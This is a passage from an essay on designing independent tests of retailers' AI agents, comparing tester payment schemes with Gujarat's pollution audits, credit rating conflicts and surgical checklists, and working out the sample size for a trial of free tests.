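Emissions at plants under the new system then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ from one another, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Enforcement was an important reason. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that the state used the new information to enforce its pollution laws, and that pollution was significantly lower within six months. Plants that exceeded the limit could no longer conceal it with false reports, and they had reason to fear action by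 the regulator.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The regulator did not adopt all of them. Its January 2015 reform introduced random assignment and a second check of the auditors' work, according to 3ie, whose account mentions neither pooled fees nor bonuses. If the pooled fee produced much of the experiment's effect, the reform may have a smaller one.

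### Copying the reform for AI

Assigning testers at random requires someone with the power to impose it. A city that requires audits of hiring tools could do this, as could an insurer or a trade association that negotiates for 40 shops. A deployer that tests voluntarily would probably refuse a tester it had not chosen, unless refusing meant losing a contract or its insurance. The organiser should draw only from testers with the relevant expertise, because someone who knows shop agents may know nothing about sepsis scores.

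A central pool is easy to copy once somebody runs one. Each shop pays a fee based on its size, and the pool pays the tester the same amount whether the agent passes or fails. That amount has to cover a proper test. If running 300 realistic conversations and reading the replies costs $15,000, a tester paid $8,000 will use generic prompts instead.

Rechecks may be the most useful part because they work even where the deployer chooses its tester. They can also make cheating unprofitable. A tester that saves $8,000 by skipping work and has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked gains nothing on average if getting caught costs it $40,000 or more. Losing its accreditation could easily cost that much.

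But an AI agent is harder to remeasure than a chimney. The vendor has to keep a copy of the exact version tested, and even then two honest testers will get different numbers. If an agent leaks in 6% of attempts, each tester should expect about 18 leaks in 300 attempts, but their counts will often differ by five or six, and occasionally by more than ten. A bonus for accuracy should allow for these differences and reward agreement with the recheck, never a pass or a large number of faults, since rewarding either would push testers towards a particular answer.

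Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that punished plants for exceeding it. New York's hiring law sets no minimum score, and no law limits how many addresses a retailer's AI agent may leak. Honest audits alone might therefore change little at a retailer, though a customer contract that sets thresholds could partly replace the regulator.

### When the rated company pays

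Credit ratings show what can happen when a company pays for an opinion about itself that investors rely on. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for these ratings. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying.

John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two largest bond rating agencies, which switched from charging investors to charging borrowers at different times. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings on average. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974. Its ratings rose most for lower-quality bonds and for bonds from which it could expect higher fees. Two agencies and one policy change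 are a small basis for a general rule, but a conflict of interest would produce this pattern.

The failure before the 2008 financial crisis was much larger. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% later lost it, according to the commission that investigated the crisis for the American government. How the agencies were paid is one explanation, but their models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

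Rating agencies do have a reason to be honest, since a rating is worthless once investors stop believing it. AIUC, which certifies agents and sells insurance on them, makes a similar argument about its own conflict of interest. But an agency builds its reputation slowly, while it collects the fee this year. A borrower can also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one.

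AI test reports, like ratings, can be copied, so shops that share a vendor can each wait for another to pay for one. The vendor ends up paying and chooses the tester. A central pool pays for the tests without letting the vendor choose who runs them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address the same conflict at the companies that build the most capable models. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. California's new registry will require its auditors to avoid conflicts of interest but does not change the payment model. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test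 AI, including two at AIUC, so they would benefit if developers bought more audits.

Their second idea is to label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence it justifies. This would make mild audits easier to recognise. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, with access to sources such as model internals, governance records and staff. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

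Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with current best practice, as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, so nobody has shown that an audit can deliver the strongest assurance they describe.

A simpler scale could work for deployers. At the lowest level, the auditor would only read the vendor's own test results. At the second, the auditor would run new conversations on a copy of the agent. At the third, the auditor would also read live transcripts and complaints of its own choosing. The retailer's customers could then ask for a particular level instead of "an independent report", and the $10,000 test would no longer qualify.

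To prevent reliance on outdated reports, the proposal would also have each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. The retailer's report would expire as soon as the vendor replaced the model, edited the instructions or connected a new tool. Deployers could adopt this rule at once, since it needs only a sentence in the report and a vendor that announces its changes.

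### When adoption does not bring safety

A deployer can use an honest test and still not become safer. The best-known warning comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. *Surgical checklists* summarises the first multi-hospital study, published in 2009, in which deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

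Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly whether they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 of the province's hospitals in the three months before and after each introduced one. Deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant, as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* also notes. The result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. This rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the first study, but the checklist may still have had a smaller effect.

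Ontario's surgical teams may have marked the checklist complete without doing the checks. The hospitals themselves reported using it in well over 90% of operations, and staff under public scrutiny have a reason to report full use. *Surgical checklists* describes patchy use in practice even where hospitals had officially introduced the list. The hospitals in the first study also received training and a lot of attention from researchers, which a mandate doesn't provide.

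The two studies' results may also differ for reasons unrelated to paper adoption. Only about 0.7% of Ontario's patients died before the checklist was introduced, half the starting rate in the first study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The first study compared hospitals before and after the checklist, with no control group, so other improvements may explain some of its 47% drop in deaths. Three months may also have been too short for Ontario's teams to change their habits.

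Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found benefits in some hospitals and not in others. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths in Scotland after the checklist was introduced. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend over the same years, so a general improvement in Scottish health care is a less likely cause. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, whose other measures may explain some of the fall. The most plausible reading is that a checklist helps when a team changes how it works and does little when the team only fills in a form, though both teams would satisfy a law that only counts forms.

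For AI, the nearest evidence is VentureBeat's June survey. Half of the 157 respondents said their organisation had released an AI feature in the past year that passed its internal tests and then failed in front of a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once. The 50% seems to be a share of all respondents, including the 8% whose organisations run no tests before release, so the figure among those that do test would be about 54%. Plumb reports that this figure was 61% in the August survey. With samples this small, the increase could easily be due to chance.

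One explanation is that the tests are poor. When VentureBeat asked what most reduces trust in automated evaluation, the most common answer (29%) was that the results match real outcomes poorly. Only 23% of organisations automatically check in real time whether a live agent's answers are right, while 51% monitor only whether it is working, for example how fast it responds. That kind of monitoring would miss an agent that confidently invents a returns period.

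Fairly good tests could also produce these survey results. A firm that releases 20 features a year, each with a 3.5% chance of failing after passing its tests, has about a 51% chance of at least one failure. If 10% of those features would have failed without testing, the tests prevented about two thirds of the failures. The survey does not give a failure rate per feature or compare firms that test with firms that don't. It also counts both incorrect answers and broken workflows as failures, so many of the failures may have been minor.

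The respondents chose to take part, and people who have recently had an embarrassing failure may be more eager to answer questions about testing. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate for businesses in general. The responses are still good evidence that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee safety, because dozens of firms reported counterexamples.

### Testing a push for adoption

An organiser can find out whether free tests create lasting demand by running an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The organiser would recruit deployers that agree in advance to accept a free test, then give it to a random half of them. A year after the free tests end, the organiser would count how many deployers in each group had paid the full price for an independent test since then. Somebody who doesn't know which group a deployer belongs to should decide whether each test was thorough enough to count.

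The experiment needs enough deployers to separate a real effect from luck. Suppose 10% of deployers would buy a test without the free offer, and the organiser wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists (the experiment's power). If p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.25, the number needed in each group is

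n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The numbers give

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

or about 100 deployers in each group. The 17 deployers in Singapore's pilot could not have answered the question, even if the organisers had withheld the test from eight of them. If none of those eight had later bought a test, five of the other nine would have had to buy one before the difference became statistically significant.

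Less favourable assumptions raise the number quickly.

| Situation | Deployers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Purchases rise from 10% to 25% | 97 |
| Purchases rise from 10% to 20% | 196 |
| Only 60% accept the free test, so purchases rise from 10% to 19% | 236 |
| Groups of five shops share a vendor and tend to behave alike (a correlation of 0.1) | 136 |

Deployers should agree to the test before the organiser draws lots, for the reason given in the third row. The organiser must compare all the deployers it assigned to each group, including those that dropped out, because the ones that accept are likely to be the keenest. In the fourth row, the organiser assigns all of a vendor's shops to the same group, so that a shop in one group doesn't benefit from a repair its vendor made for a shop in the other.

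The earlier estimate, based on the Singapore pilot's hours, was $7,500 to $15,000 a test, so 100 free tests would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million. If the offer worked as hoped, it would produce 15 more paying deployers than doing nothing, at a cost of $50,000 to $100,000 for each additional deployer. That is expensive if each of them buys only one more test, but much less so if they test every year or if their vendors repair agents that hundreds of other shops use.

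The organiser should not promise the comparison group a free test later. Deployers that expect one have a reason to delay buying their own, which would make the offer look more effective than it was. A fixed payment for answering the final questions is a safer way to keep the group involved.

Whether a deployer pays for a repeat test is still weak evidence about harm. Measuring harm by counting incidents would require about 1,500 deployers in each group, as in the insurance example. Measuring faults directly would be cheaper. Once the paid tests have been counted, one independent tester could run the same unpublished conversations on all 200 systems and compare how often the agents in each group give out an address.
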